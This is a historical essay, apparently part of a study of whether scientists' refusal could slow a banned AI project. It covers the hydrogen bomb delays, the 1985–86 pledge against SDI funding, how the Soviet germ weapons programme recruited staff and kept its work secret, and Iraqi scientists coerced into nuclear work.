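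In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe (1952) argued that work on the hydrogen bomb had gone as fast as the physics allowed, because the design that Truman approved was no good. That design rested on calculations that Teller's group had made in 1946. In 1950 Ulam, working with one assistant and no fast computer, found that the bomb would need far more tritium than Teller had estimated. The reactors to make the tritium would have cost about $250 million. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that even if the deuterium ignited, the reaction would probably die out. By the end of the year Teller had no workable plan.

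Teller and Ulam's solution, proposed on 9 March 1951, was to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel, which made it much easier to burn. Bethe thought the discovery was largely accidental, partly because Ulam had been trying to improve atomic bombs when he thought of using one to compress material. Bethe argued that a larger staff would only have worked harder on the wrong design. Teller replied that the idea had grown naturally out of earlier work, and that more effort would therefore have produced it sooner. Galison and Bernstein remark that Teller's critics were now praising his genius while he played it down.

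Neither man was neutral, since Bethe was defending Los Alamos, Oppenheimer and his own conduct, while Teller was justifying years of complaints about all three. But events after March 1951 support Bethe. Los Alamos adopted the new design at once, the committee backed it in June, and Mike exploded less than twenty months after the proposal. Teller had wanted the test four to six months earlier. Bethe answered that the designers had found a serious fault in March 1952 and barely had time to correct it.

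The case that opposition caused some delay to the bomb is stronger for the years before 1951. Ulam needed only one assistant to find the flaw in Teller's plan, so a few more good theorists might have found it years earlier. Bethe conceded that they might have known by the autumn of 1949 that the old design would fail, but he doubted this would have led them to the new one. Even with the right idea, they would have lacked the fast computers and advanced atomic bombs that Mike required. Conscience also had little to do with the shortage of theorists in those years, since most had left in 1946 to return to teaching and research.

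Refusals after Truman's decision probably delayed the project by some months at most. Teller and Wheeler reported in the summer of 1950 that a shortage of the right theorists was a major bottleneck. Fitzpatrick adds that Teller spent much of that year travelling to recruit people instead of helping to find out whether the Super would work. The refusals therefore took research time from the man with the most ideas, though nobody can say whether he would otherwise have found the answer sooner.

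Oppenheimer's opposition did not stop the hydrogen bomb, but the accusation that he had delayed it damaged his career. Several scientists who favoured the Super urged Truman not to reappoint him to the committee, and in 1952 Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge lapse. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his resistance to the hydrogen bomb was a central charge.

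## The 1985–86 pledge to refuse missile-defence money

In 1985 and 1986, about 6,500 American scientists and graduate students pledged to turn down money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme meant to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. By contrast, the twelve physicists who protested against the hydrogen bomb in 1950 never promised to stay away from that project.

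President Ronald Reagan proposed the programme in a speech on 23 March 1983, when he asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Its planners imagined several layers of defence, including lasers and particle beams, that would strike missiles and warheads at different stages of flight. Critics called it "Star Wars". Thomsen (2018) points out in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* that the system might have had to stop every one of thousands of warheads, since a single warhead could destroy a city.

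SDI was legal and public, although officials classified much of the research. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union banned all but a very small missile defence, and the SDI office had orders to keep its research within the treaty. The Pentagon planned to spend $26 billion over five years. Congress provided $1.4 billion for 1985 and $2.76 billion for 1986, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a fact sheet by GAO, Congress's auditor.

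### How the pledge began

In the autumn of 1984 the SDI office set up a branch to fund research at universities and small businesses. The branch's director, James Ionson, reportedly told university researchers in March 1985 that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program". MIT's president, Paul Gray, repeated these remarks in a graduation speech that June and called them part of a "manipulative effort" to make universities appear to endorse SDI. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* quotes him as saying, "This university will not be so used." MIT still let its professors take SDI contracts if they could publish the results. Ionson later denied that he had wanted to win support on campus, and *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* quotes him as calling the idea "absolute garbage".

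Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student at Cornell, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher there, started a campaign against SDI grants in May 1985 and took a petition to the faculty in June. Two physicists at the University of Illinois, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, started another, and the organisers soon merged them. Signers stated that nobody could build a defence reliable enough to protect the American population, and that a weaker one would only encourage both sides to build more weapons. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same.

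A pledge like this can deny a project labour, so that posts stay empty or go to less capable people. It can also deny the project legitimacy by showing voters and politicians that respected experts refuse to work on it. The organisers mostly wanted to deny SDI legitimacy. The text warned scientists who disliked SDI but wanted its grants that their participation would "contribute to the political acceptance of SDI", and it ended with the hope of persuading the public and Congress. Kogut said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan’s ‘star wars’* that slowing the programme's growth would give Congress time to reassess and scrap it.

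### Who signed

By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities of the faculty in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included 57% of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to a September 1986 report reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*. Within a few months, 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed. Three-quarters of Princeton's physics faculty and 60% of its mathematicians also signed.

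The pledge campaign's growth in the United States soon slowed. It had nearly 7,000 American signatures in October 1986 and only a little more than 7,000 in early 1988, although thousands of scientists in Japan, Canada and Britain had signed by then. Wright said that most scientists went back to their research once the issue felt less urgent.

A poll of physicists suggests that many who opposed SDI would still have worked on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI, paid a polling company to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%, and basic research was what the SDI office said it was offering universities.

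Some scientists could also sign without losing any income, such as those who studied galaxies and had never applied for military money. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist who wanted his colleagues to go much further and strike, said that signing a petition was "relatively easy" and caused most people little discomfort. The promise was harder for others, such as Ronald Probstein, a missile expert at MIT. He was reluctant to turn down SDI funding because other money was scarce, but he refused it anyway.

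### Who wanted the money

The SDI office's university branch received about 3,000 inquiries after it began recruiting in the spring of 1985. By August, academics had submitted close to 2,000 applications, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ stirs debate at colleges*. An SDI official said the office didn't "really get excited by two or three universities that don't like what we're doing".

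The official had reason to be calm, because the branch had far more applications than it could fund. GAO reports that by February 1986 the branch had awarded 94 research contracts from its 1985 budget, or about one for every 21 applications. Some applicants may have been hoping for later funding, and many proposals were no doubt poor. But if nine in ten applicants had signed the pledge, the remaining 200 or so applications would still have been enough to fill those contracts.

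At Cornell, where the pledge began, the director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the department's faculty were interested in SDI contracts. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that those most likely to take part worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. These fields were much closer to the programme's needs than most of the signers' physics research.

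Supporters of SDI also organised. By May 1986 about 90 scientists, half of them physicists, had joined the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, but signers of the pledge outnumbered them by about 70 to one. The committee's acting chairman was Frederick Seitz, who had signed the 1950 protest against the hydrogen bomb, and its members included John Wheeler, who had gone to Los Alamos to work on that bomb.

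That ratio is a poor guide to how many scientists would have taken the money. Kogut himself thought that few physicists would publicly defend space-based defences, even if they wanted to work on SDI-funded projects. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, thought supporters had little reason to organise because nobody was really threatening their right to do the work. A government can staff a project with scientists who quietly accept contracts without ever signing a statement in its favour.

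### Why the programme stayed staffed

Most SDI work took place outside universities. Of the $959 million in 1985 contract money that GAO could classify, businesses received 83.4%, the Department of Energy's national laboratories 6.6% and universities 1.9%. The records were incomplete, but the missing contracts were too small to change these shares much. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said in reply to the petitions that only a small percentage of engineers and technical staff had signed and that very little SDI research was basic research. The spending figures support him, although he was defending his own programme.

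Leading professors did much of the work at Los Alamos in 1943. By 1985 their successors still had great prestige, but a missile-defence programme could largely do without them, because defence work had been moving away from the leading universities for years. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, describes how student protests during the Vietnam War made campuses look risky for military laboratories, while technology companies grew up in the suburbs. When military budgets fell in the early 1970s, many of these companies dismissed expensive scientists with doctorates from Harvard or MIT and hired younger, more specialised engineers.

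Scientists at companies and government laboratories were better placed to deny SDI labour, and many disliked the programme, but they could not easily sign the pledge. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, explained that most of them did not have to apply for funds, so a promise not to apply meant nothing, and a promise not to do the work was "the same as saying you want to quit your job". He and others instead wrote *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which more than 2,100 scientists and engineers from over 130 laboratories eventually signed. The signatories asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but did not promise to stop working on it.

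The programme also started with a workforce. According to the Reagan Library (2025), SDI brought together 16 existing missile-defence programmes run by the armed services, the Pentagon's research agency and the national laboratories. Their staff were already doing the work when the government renamed it and put it under a central office. Something similar happened at universities. J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, used SDI money for pioneering research on growing semiconductor crystals, and Charles writes that for Shealy the programme wasn't about shooting down missiles.

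Relabelling makes the effect of a refusal harder to see. A professor could join SDI without changing research topic, and one who refused could often do similar work with Air Force or Navy money. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, went further by changing fields. He had spent 20 years on optical computing, which uses light to process information, but decided to concentrate on medical imaging because the military had become so interested in optical computing. SDI had not been paying him, but his decision took an experienced researcher out of a field the programme might have used.

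A few other specialists left jobs inside the programme. The Scientist's *So They Say* reports that Peter Hagelstein, the main designer of the X-ray laser that helped inspire SDI, resigned from the Livermore weapons laboratory and took a post at MIT. Richard Ruquist, a physicist with 27 years in defence research, left a contractor in 1987 after concluding that the shield would be dangerous as well as ineffective. Roy Woodruff, who had managed Livermore's X-ray laser research, resigned from that post in October 1985 because he thought Edward Teller and a colleague were misleading officials about its progress. Woodruff still supported the research, so he was protesting their claims rather than refusing to build the weapon.

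David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. He had decided that nobody could build a missile defence the country could trust. He wrote that his decision would not stop the programme, but that there would be no programme if everyone who knew it could not work refused to take part. He was probably right on both points. SDI was paying for several kinds of weapon and sensor at once, so losing an expert in one of them would not have stopped work on the rest.

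Ionson had orders to recruit "the most brilliant minds in our country". When many of them refused, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". The remark appears in *Science and the Military*, a January 1988 special issue of Science for the People, a magazine that opposed military research. Teller had argued the opposite when recruiting for the hydrogen bomb. Ionson's view is more plausible for routine engineering than for finding new ideas, and SDI needed both. The pledge may therefore have deprived the programme of some good ideas even though it left few posts empty, but nobody has measured that loss.

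University contracts grew quickly while the pledge was spreading. In the same issue, Robert Krinsky puts SDI's payments to universities, adjusted for inflation, at $24 million in 1985, $133 million in 1986 and $101 million in 1987. The 1986 figure exceeds the university branch's budget for that year, $111 million, so Krinsky presumably counted money from other parts of SDI. Payments fell in 1987, but there is no sign that the boycott caused this by leaving the office short of applicants, and universities still received about four times as much as in 1985.

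Refusing military money was also becoming harder for young scientists. The Pentagon by then controlled 73% of federal research and development spending, according to a speaker quoted in Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*. An analyst who surveyed new physics graduates said more and more of them complained about their job prospects outside defence. In one typical comment, a graduate reported struggling to find a job after ruling out defence-related work.

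### The academic-freedom objection

Some scientists distrusted both SDI and the campaign against it. Jack Ruina wrote in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals, but he urged "extreme caution" in pressing colleagues about what research to do and whose money to take. He argued that scientists constantly judge one another's research, and that these judgements properly influence what their colleagues do. If they also begin to judge whose cause is just, a researcher may change projects to please colleagues, regardless of the quality of the work. Ruina thought even informal pressure of this kind did harm.

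The organisers had already argued in the pledge that SDI itself threatened academic freedom. SDI officials admitted that they might classify a successful project that had begun as open research, and export laws could restrict what scientists published. The organisers also did not accept that taking the money was a private choice. The Cornell physicist David Mermin said that "no set of disclaimers" could cancel the endorsement that every application would convey to Congress.

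Siekevitz replied to Ruina in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*. He agreed that organised resistance could harm universities, but pointed out that research funds also come from a political process, and wrote that scientists should be free to resist political pressure and to tell others why. The Pentagon was applying such pressure. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, a senior official there, told senators that he was not keen to fund people who outspokenly rejected the department's aims, "even for basic research".

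Ruina's objection is strongest when a young researcher needs the approval of a department in which most professors have signed. It is weaker against the pledge as a whole, because signers bound only themselves. Some campaigners at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus, but they dropped the idea. The faculty at Tufts University voted that nobody should do such research there, but the administration declined to enforce the vote. Yet a professional norm depends on the kind of disapproval that Ruina disliked, because without it the only people who will refuse a job are those who already object to it.

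### Whether the pledge worked in Congress

In October 1987 a spokesman for the SDI office told Science for the People that there had been "absolutely no impact", because the programme had a large and capable staff. The spokesman addressed the pledge's effect on staffing but not on the programme's legitimacy. The programme's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, had been more candid a year earlier, when he said the campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that many of the signers were people he would very much like to have "in favor of what we're doing". He seems to have been more concerned about lacking their support than their labour.

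Congress began to resist the programme's growth. Reagan asked for $5.7 billion for 1988, and Congress tried to cut that by $2 billion and to restrict testing. Richard Perle, until recently a senior Pentagon official, said SDI was "in real trouble". But a $2 billion cut would still have left SDI about $3.7 billion, well above its 1986 budget. Kogut had hoped that slower growth would lead Congress to scrap the programme, but by early 1988 there were signs only of slower growth.

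It is unclear how much of this the pledge caused. One congressional aide said that support for SDI had become "very thin" but could not say how much of that was due to the boycott. Senator Bennett Johnston, a critic of the programme, credited scientists in general with tearing away its "veil of hype". Congress had also heard from the laboratory scientists, and in April 1987 an American Physical Society study concluded that at least ten more years of intensive research were needed to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence. Cost was also a concern, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 had raised doubts about any plan that relied on launching equipment into space. The pledge probably helped by making scientists' opposition visible before the detailed studies appeared.

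The pledge seems to have reached politicians more than the public. Gronlund spoke to almost 300 peace activists at a conference in Texas and found that fewer than half had heard of the boycott. The share of Americans who thought a missile shield could work fell only from 62% in January 1985 to 58% in November.

The organisers could achieve this much without depriving any laboratory of staff because Congress had to approve SDI's funding every year, in public. A covert AI project would avoid that public scrutiny by hiding its budget, so a pledge could hinder it only by denying it workers or by making recruits more likely to report it. Before a ban is in place, however, a pledge could help persuade governments to adopt one.

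In September 1987 two American groups began circulating a pledge not to take part in research on biological and chemical weapons, and said the boycott of SDI had inspired them. Several hundred people signed in the first two months. In 2018 AI researchers made a similar public pledge about weapons that choose their own targets.

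## The Soviet germ weapons programme: staffing a banned project in secret

In 1987, when American scientists began pledging not to work on biological weapons, the Soviet Union had been developing them for more than a decade in breach of a treaty it had signed. Biological weapons cause disease with live germs or the poisons that living things produce. The Soviet programme is the closest case to a covert AI project, because a superpower secretly broke a ban it had accepted and recruited tens of thousands of people for the work. Western governments suspected the breach, but no senior insider reached them until 1989.

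### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs and toxins as weapons. It allows research on vaccines and other defences, and has no inspection system. President Nixon had already renounced such weapons in November 1969.

The Soviet programme began in 1928 but was making little progress by the late 1960s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, blames generals who preferred nuclear weapons and the ruined state of Soviet biology. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the state suppressed genetics until 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good party connections, saw a way to revive the field. He and his colleagues decided to "play the military card", in Zilinskas's phrase, and told the leadership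 that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. This helped persuade the government to pursue the work before it began recruiting scientists to do it.

According to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), a secret decree launched the new effort in 1971. A second decree, in 1973, created Biopreparat, an agency that passed for a civilian maker of medicines. The Ministry of Defence funded the agency and supplied most of its staff, but many of Biopreparat's plants also made real drugs and veterinary products.

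Smithson interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists. The fullest single account is *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), a memoir that Ken Alibek, an army doctor who was Biopreparat's deputy head from 1988 to 1992, wrote with a journalist. Alibek is a more reliable witness to his own recruitment than to the size of the arsenal. American intelligence and defence officials thought he exaggerated how much the programme could produce. He also describes planning to load germs onto the SS-18, a large missile, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the standard history of the programme concludes that nobody ever completed such a system. In an earlier article, Zilinskas noted that the scientists who had talked came from the ostensibly civilian side, while the larger military side had stayed silent.

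### Sixty thousand employees, a few thousand researchers

Alibek puts the workforce at more than 60,000 at its peak in the late 1980s, counting research, testing, production and equipment design. About 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat. The common estimates of 30,000 to 40,000 appear to cover only that agency. Smithson gives a total of about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, including 15,000 under the military directorate for germ weapons and 10,000 at the Ministry of Agriculture, which developed diseases of crops and livestock. Smithson's figures rely heavily on Alibek, so they are not an independent check on his.

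More than 10,000 people lived and worked at Omutninsk, a compound in the forests of western Russia where Alibek trained, and recruiters did not have to persuade most of them to make weapons. The workers who ran its industrial plant made pesticides and did not know that the young graduates there were practising for weapons work. Convicts from a nearby labour camp put up the new buildings.

Far fewer people understood the science. Sergei Popov, a biochemist who worked on genetically altered germs, guessed in a 2000 interview that there had been a few thousand researchers, with perhaps several dozen at his own level (*Interview with Serguei Popov*, reposted on a blog by jbmoore61, 2008). A few thousand is also the low end of Scher's estimate for frontier AI researchers, so the Soviet programme is a fair test of whether a state can fill that many expert posts in secret.

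### How recruiters found people

In April 1975 a colonel from Biopreparat's personnel division visited the medical institute in Tomsk, Siberia, where Alibek was finishing his training as a military doctor. The colonel asked to see students who had specialised in infectious diseases, and Alibek thinks a teacher had passed on his name. The colonel said only that he worked for an organisation attached to the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, and that the job had "something to do with biological defense". Alibek, who was 25, assumed that this was not the whole truth but was "too flattered by his attention to care".

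Alibek's interview took less than ten minutes. He filled in security forms and promised to tell nobody, including his parents. Officials then checked his family for any hint of disloyalty. At graduation he and four classmates received the same assignment, given as a post office box number. He had expected to go to Moscow but was sent to Omutninsk. By the time anyone told him what the work was, he was a junior officer under orders in a guarded compound.

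Popov joined through people he knew. His wife was a student of Lev Sandakhchiev, who later ran Vector, the programme's virus institute in Siberia, and Sandakhchiev badly wanted him. Popov says he knew nothing then about the specific programmes. He was assigned to make artificial genes, which was exciting work for a chemist in 1976. Within the year he headed a department of 50 or 60 people.

Older experts were harder to mislead. In the winter of 1972, a government car took Igor Domaradsky, a geneticist who had directed anti-plague institutes, from his hotel near Moscow to the Kremlin, where an official offered him a post studying antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and tularemia. Alibek and Handelman report that he knew the work was for weapons but believed he could use it as cover to continue his own research.

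### What recruits learned, and when

Popov describes at least four levels of secrecy. Staff at the lowest level heard the "open legend", that the institute did ordinary academic research and no weapons programme existed. People cleared for the next level heard the "closed legend", that there was a secret programme but it was purely defensive. Those at the third level learned that the programme included offensive work and were told about some of it. Fourth-level documents explained particular weapons projects and how they fitted together. Popov, a department head, saw such documents only once.

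Many of the scientists Smithson describes began with ordinary research jobs, such as studying how a virus causes disease. They found it odd that they could not talk to colleagues in the next laboratory, and they noticed the heavy security at nearby buildings. They suspected weapons work but did not dare to ask, and one vomited within minutes of the briefing that confirmed their suspicion.

Staff at every level signed secrecy agreements. According to Popov, people became involved "step by step, in such a way that there is no way back". Each step was small, and anyone who balked at a later one had already spent years on the work and knew too much for the KGB, the security service, to let them go easily.

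Alibek went through the process faster. In his first days at Omutninsk he signed a pledge never to reveal what he did there, and forms that described the work as defensive. A KGB officer then told him that the Soviet Union had signed an international treaty banning biological weapons. The officer added that the United States had signed it too, and that "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed this as well. The talk lasted five minutes, and no official raised an ethical question with him again.

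So the recruits knew about the ban, and Alibek writes that they soon had no doubt about the real purpose of their training. Even so, the defensive story gave them an acceptable description of their work while they got used to it.

Biopreparat's employees had to help keep its work secret from outsiders. The agency gave Alibek two identity documents, one of which identified him as a civilian. People living near the institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, were told that it studied infectious diseases. By 1988 the agency had a manual of answers to questions that foreign inspectors might ask, which employees had to memorise. It also spent the equivalent of $400,000 on a false identity for its plants, including blueprints for a fictional defence laboratory. A covert AI project could use many of the same methods, with medical or safety research as its cover story.

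### Genetics, status and a minister's pay

Many biologists wanted the research opportunities and equipment the programme offered. Lysenko had set Soviet genetics back a generation, and they had watched Western laboratories learn to move genes between organisms. Biopreparat let them do the same, with American, Japanese and French equipment. Domaradsky wrote in his memoirs that hardly anyone who "escaped the temptations offered by the government" had a successful career, or even the chance to work. His remark implies that some biologists did stay out, and that their careers suffered for it. He also admitted that his own moral doubts arose only later.

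Alibek was troubled because he could not reconcile his doctor's oath to do no harm with his love of laboratory work. Success seems to have ended his doubts. In his next post, at Berdsk in Siberia, he and a friend set up a laboratory with equipment from unopened crates and found a better way to grow a germ that causes a long, painful illness. He became a senior scientist two years after leaving medical school, and came to think he had found "the best of all possible worlds".

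The programme paid well, and Alibek eventually earned as much as a government minister. He thought money mattered less than privilege in the Soviet system. Smithson lists special shops, reserved holiday resorts, awards and promotions among the rewards for top scientists. In exchange they lived in remote closed cities left off maps, worked long hours and took vaccines with harsh side effects. The state was the only employer for a Soviet geneticist who refused, whereas Rasetti could refuse to work on the bomb and keep his university post.

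### "The Americans are lying"

The claim that the United States was cheating excused the work and also made refusing look like a danger to the country. Officials repeated it constantly, and Popov says that no one doubted it and that there was no way to check. Alibek's colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons was a trick. They noticed that the US Army kept a medical unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the old centre of American germ warfare, and assumed that it hid a weapons programme just as Biopreparat did.

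The United States had encouraged this mistaken belief. In the late 1960s it fed the Soviet Union false information implying that the Americans had a secret germ weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the standard history calls this deception "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a belief that helped drive the Soviet programme. Under an AI ban, a state that bluffed about its own secret progress could likewise help its rival recruit scientists.

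Visits to the West could break the belief that the Americans had a germ weapons programme of their own. Popov visited England in 1979 and began to suspect that the Americans were doing nothing, although he stayed in the Soviet programme for another 13 years. In December 1991 Alibek toured four American sites with a Soviet delegation that expected to find weapons. One colonel tasted a suspicious pile of powder that turned out to be road salt, and another climbed a water tower to inspect it. The Americans had two anthrax specialists at Fort Detrick, while the Soviet side had two thousand. At a former weapons plant in Arkansas, Alibek picked up a dusty notebook with entries from 1973.

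Alibek was convinced that there was no American programme, but the military members of the group were not. His superiors attached a summary to the delegation's report claiming the visit had proved that one existed. He concluded that senior officials must have known the truth for years and had used the threat to motivate people like him. He later told The Independent that learning there was no American threat made him see his 17 years in the Soviet programme as a mistake. His account is convenient for him, since it presents him as more a dupe than a willing weapon-maker. But Popov and the people Smithson interviewed describe the same official line, so the deception is not in doubt.

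### Refusing, leaving and working badly

Smithson writes that many of the scientists objected on grounds of conscience but felt they could not quit "without extreme consequences". She does not estimate how many objected. They had good reason to be afraid. In the 1930s Stalin's police had arrested microbiologists and put some of them to work in prison laboratories. According to Zilinskas, a few stayed on there willingly after their release. In the 1970s and 1980s the KGB spied constantly on the staff, censors controlled the press, and special courts handled the programme's legal affairs.

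The consequences of openly refusing are much less clear than in Iraq's nuclear programme, where refusal could mean prison and torture. Alibek tried to leave once, early on, and was not treated harshly. The trainees argued about the work over drinks at a restaurant in Omutninsk. Some were proud of it and others were repelled. Alibek's friend Vladimir Rumyantsev said, "We're doctors! How can we do this?" and took to lying on his bed with a bottle of vodka.

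After four months Alibek travelled five hours by train to Kirov to post a letter to his father, which he hoped the KGB would not open. In it he asked his father, a decorated veteran, to request the transfer from the defence minister on the ground that an old soldier needed his son near home. Like Rotblat at Los Alamos, Alibek gave a family reason for leaving. The minister replied warmly that the country could not spare him. The reply thrilled his father, and Alibek soon felt flattered too. Nobody in his training group left, and Rumyantsev went with him to Berdsk to help build the laboratory.

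There is little sign that reluctant scientists did bad work on purpose. Bonfire, a project to create a new kind of toxin weapon, took about 15 years to produce a result, but the biology was hard enough to explain the delay. In 1979 Alibek complained that Berdsk never had enough scientists, but he did not attribute the shortage to moral objections. Smithson points out that Soviet workers in general falsified records to meet impossible targets, and Alibek hid an infection he caught in a laboratory accident in 1983 because he feared his superiors' reaction. A manager would therefore have struggled to tell an objector from an ordinary employee protecting himself.

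The clearest foot-dragging came from diplomats, who had to deny the programme abroad although nobody had officially told them about it. Alibek and Handelman describe one deputy foreign minister announcing with a broad smile that a colleague would take over the job. In early 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, would not sign a document full of false assurances. Officials got his new deputy, Viktor Karpov, to sign instead, though he first told Alibek that he knew none of it was true.

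### The defectors of 1989 and 1992

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad that developed ways of turning germs into usable weapons. In October 1989 he travelled to Paris to look at a French company's equipment, and from there he defected to Britain. He was the first scientist or technician to defect from the agency. Alibek, who had approved the trip, remembered him as depressed, unsure what he had achieved and worried about compulsory retirement at 55, so conscience may not have been his only motive.

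His defection came about 18 years after the decree that launched the programme. The one major leak in the meantime came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. An émigré magazine reported the accident within months, and American intelligence had a useful account from a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the victims. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and many in the West were unsure what to believe. Zilinskas, later a leading historian of the programme, wrote in 1980 that "no nation would be so stupid" as to put such a plant near a large city. Alibek told PBS Frontline's *Plague War* that severe American pressure at that point would have ended the programme by the mid-1980s, though this is only his guess.

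After defecting, Pasechnik revealed what Biopreparat was for. Frank Malinoski, an American doctor who helped inspect Vector in 1991, recalled in PBS Frontline's *Frank Malinoski* that Pasechnik had given substance to what intelligence agencies had long suspected. But the work continued. Britain and the United States protested only in private, partly because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, while he was negotiating on other weapons. The Soviet government removed the secret projects from Pasechnik's institute, lied in its reply to the protests and, by Alibek's account, went on developing new weapons for two more years.

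Alibek resigned from the army and then from Biopreparat in early 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. His chief called him a traitor and said he was not allowed to leave, but Alibek walked out. Officials in Kazakhstan, his newly independent homeland, offered to make him a general if he would run a weapons directorate there. He refused and told them the 1972 treaty forbade it. The police were watching him, and he could not get passports for his family. He contacted a Pentagon official he had met on his American tour and fled to the United States, where he gave the Americans their first full picture of the programme. President Boris Yeltsin banned offensive work in April 1992 and admitted that year that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, though Russian officials have since gone back to denying it. Even with Alibek's information, Western governments did not know what had become of the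 work at the closed military sites, according to *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

Popov left in 1992 too. He had no money for food, and British friends found him a research place. He thinks the KGB let him go because it hoped to share in the money his science would bring. All three men left when they had a way out, and two of them waited until the Soviet Union was collapsing or gone.

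### Whether Soviet biologists had a norm to break

The Soviet Union publicly condemned germ warfare. An official paper of 1951 called it "a gross perversion" of science, and doctors swore to do no harm. Rumyantsev's outburst and the scientist who vomited show that some people took such ideas seriously. But a professional norm depends on colleagues noticing breaches and thinking less of those who commit them. Here the breach was secret, and the most respected men in the field were committing it. Ovchinnikov was vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, and several other prominent academicians sat on the council that supervised the weapons research, so a young biologist who looked to them for an example would have learned to see the work as an honour.

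Soviet scientists could defy the state together when they cared enough. During the Lysenko years, Zilinskas writes, some directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences to let them continue their work. There is no known case of directors sheltering biologists who wanted to avoid weapons work. Fear cannot fully explain this difference, because scientists depended on the state for everything in both cases. They apparently had no shared objection to germ weapons as strong as their commitment to genetics.

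Because Soviet society was closed, it is hard to say how the same recruits would have behaved elsewhere. They could not travel, read a free press or move to another employer, and some who stayed might have left at once if they could. An AI researcher in a democracy can do all three, and may have heard colleagues argue about the dangers of the work for years before a recruiter calls. The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted would also let inspectors interview researchers and would offer whistleblowers asylum, neither of which the 1972 convention provided. A government as closed as the Soviet one could still train its own specialists from youth, as Biopreparat did, and keep them from meeting anyone who might tell them the other side was not cheating.

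## Iraq's nuclear programme: refusal punished by prison and torture

Saddam Hussein's government asked two senior Iraqi scientists to build an atomic bomb while holding them both prisoner. Hussain al-Shahristani refused and spent ten more years in captivity, while Jafar Dhia Jafar agreed and went on to lead the programme. Less is known about the Soviet Union, where nobody can say for certain what the state would have done to a biologist who openly refused to make germ weapons.

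Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, promising not to build nuclear weapons. International inspectors visited its declared sites, but they did not learn how large its secret programme was until after the 1991 Gulf War. The programme employed thousands of people.

### Shahristani's refusal

In 1979 Shahristani and Jafar were friends in their late thirties, with senior posts at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre outside Baghdad. Shahristani was a devout Shia Muslim, and the revolution in Iran that year had made Saddam's government suspicious of Shia activists. On 4 December the secret police arrested Shahristani at work. *The Achilles Trap* (Coll, 2024) attributes the arrest to Shahristani's contacts with an underground Shia party, though he was not a member.

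The police hung Shahristani from a hook, beat him and gave him electric shocks for 22 days. They believed that Jafar had helped to sabotage reactor parts awaiting shipment from France, but Israeli agents had done it. They offered to free Shahristani if he would call his friend Jafar a traitor, but he refused. A party court then sentenced him to life in prison.

In this account, he was tortured in custody before anyone there asked him to build a bomb. Security and Human Rights Monitor's account of his September 1991 testimony in Geneva instead describes the torture as an attempt to make him build one. His explanation in an interview with Fisk (1997), *Iraq's chamber of horrors*, is closer to Coll's. He said he had told Saddam in 1979 that weapons work would break the treaty, but he linked his arrest to his complaints about the persecution of Shias. His objection to the bomb may have counted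 against him, but the interrogators asked about religion and sabotage.

In mid-1980 guards moved Shahristani to a comfortable house with a cook. Barzan al-Tikriti, Saddam's half-brother and intelligence chief, visited him there and said that a bomb would give Iraq "a long arm to reshape the map of the Middle East". Shahristani answered that he knew nothing about making one. By Shahristani's own account, which Savill reports in *Iraqi scientist delivers testimony of terror*, Barzan told him that anyone unwilling to serve their country did not deserve to be alive. Shahristani replied that he had a different view of what counted as service. According to Coll, Shahristani had concluded in the torture rooms that Saddam would use any new weapon on Iraqis first.

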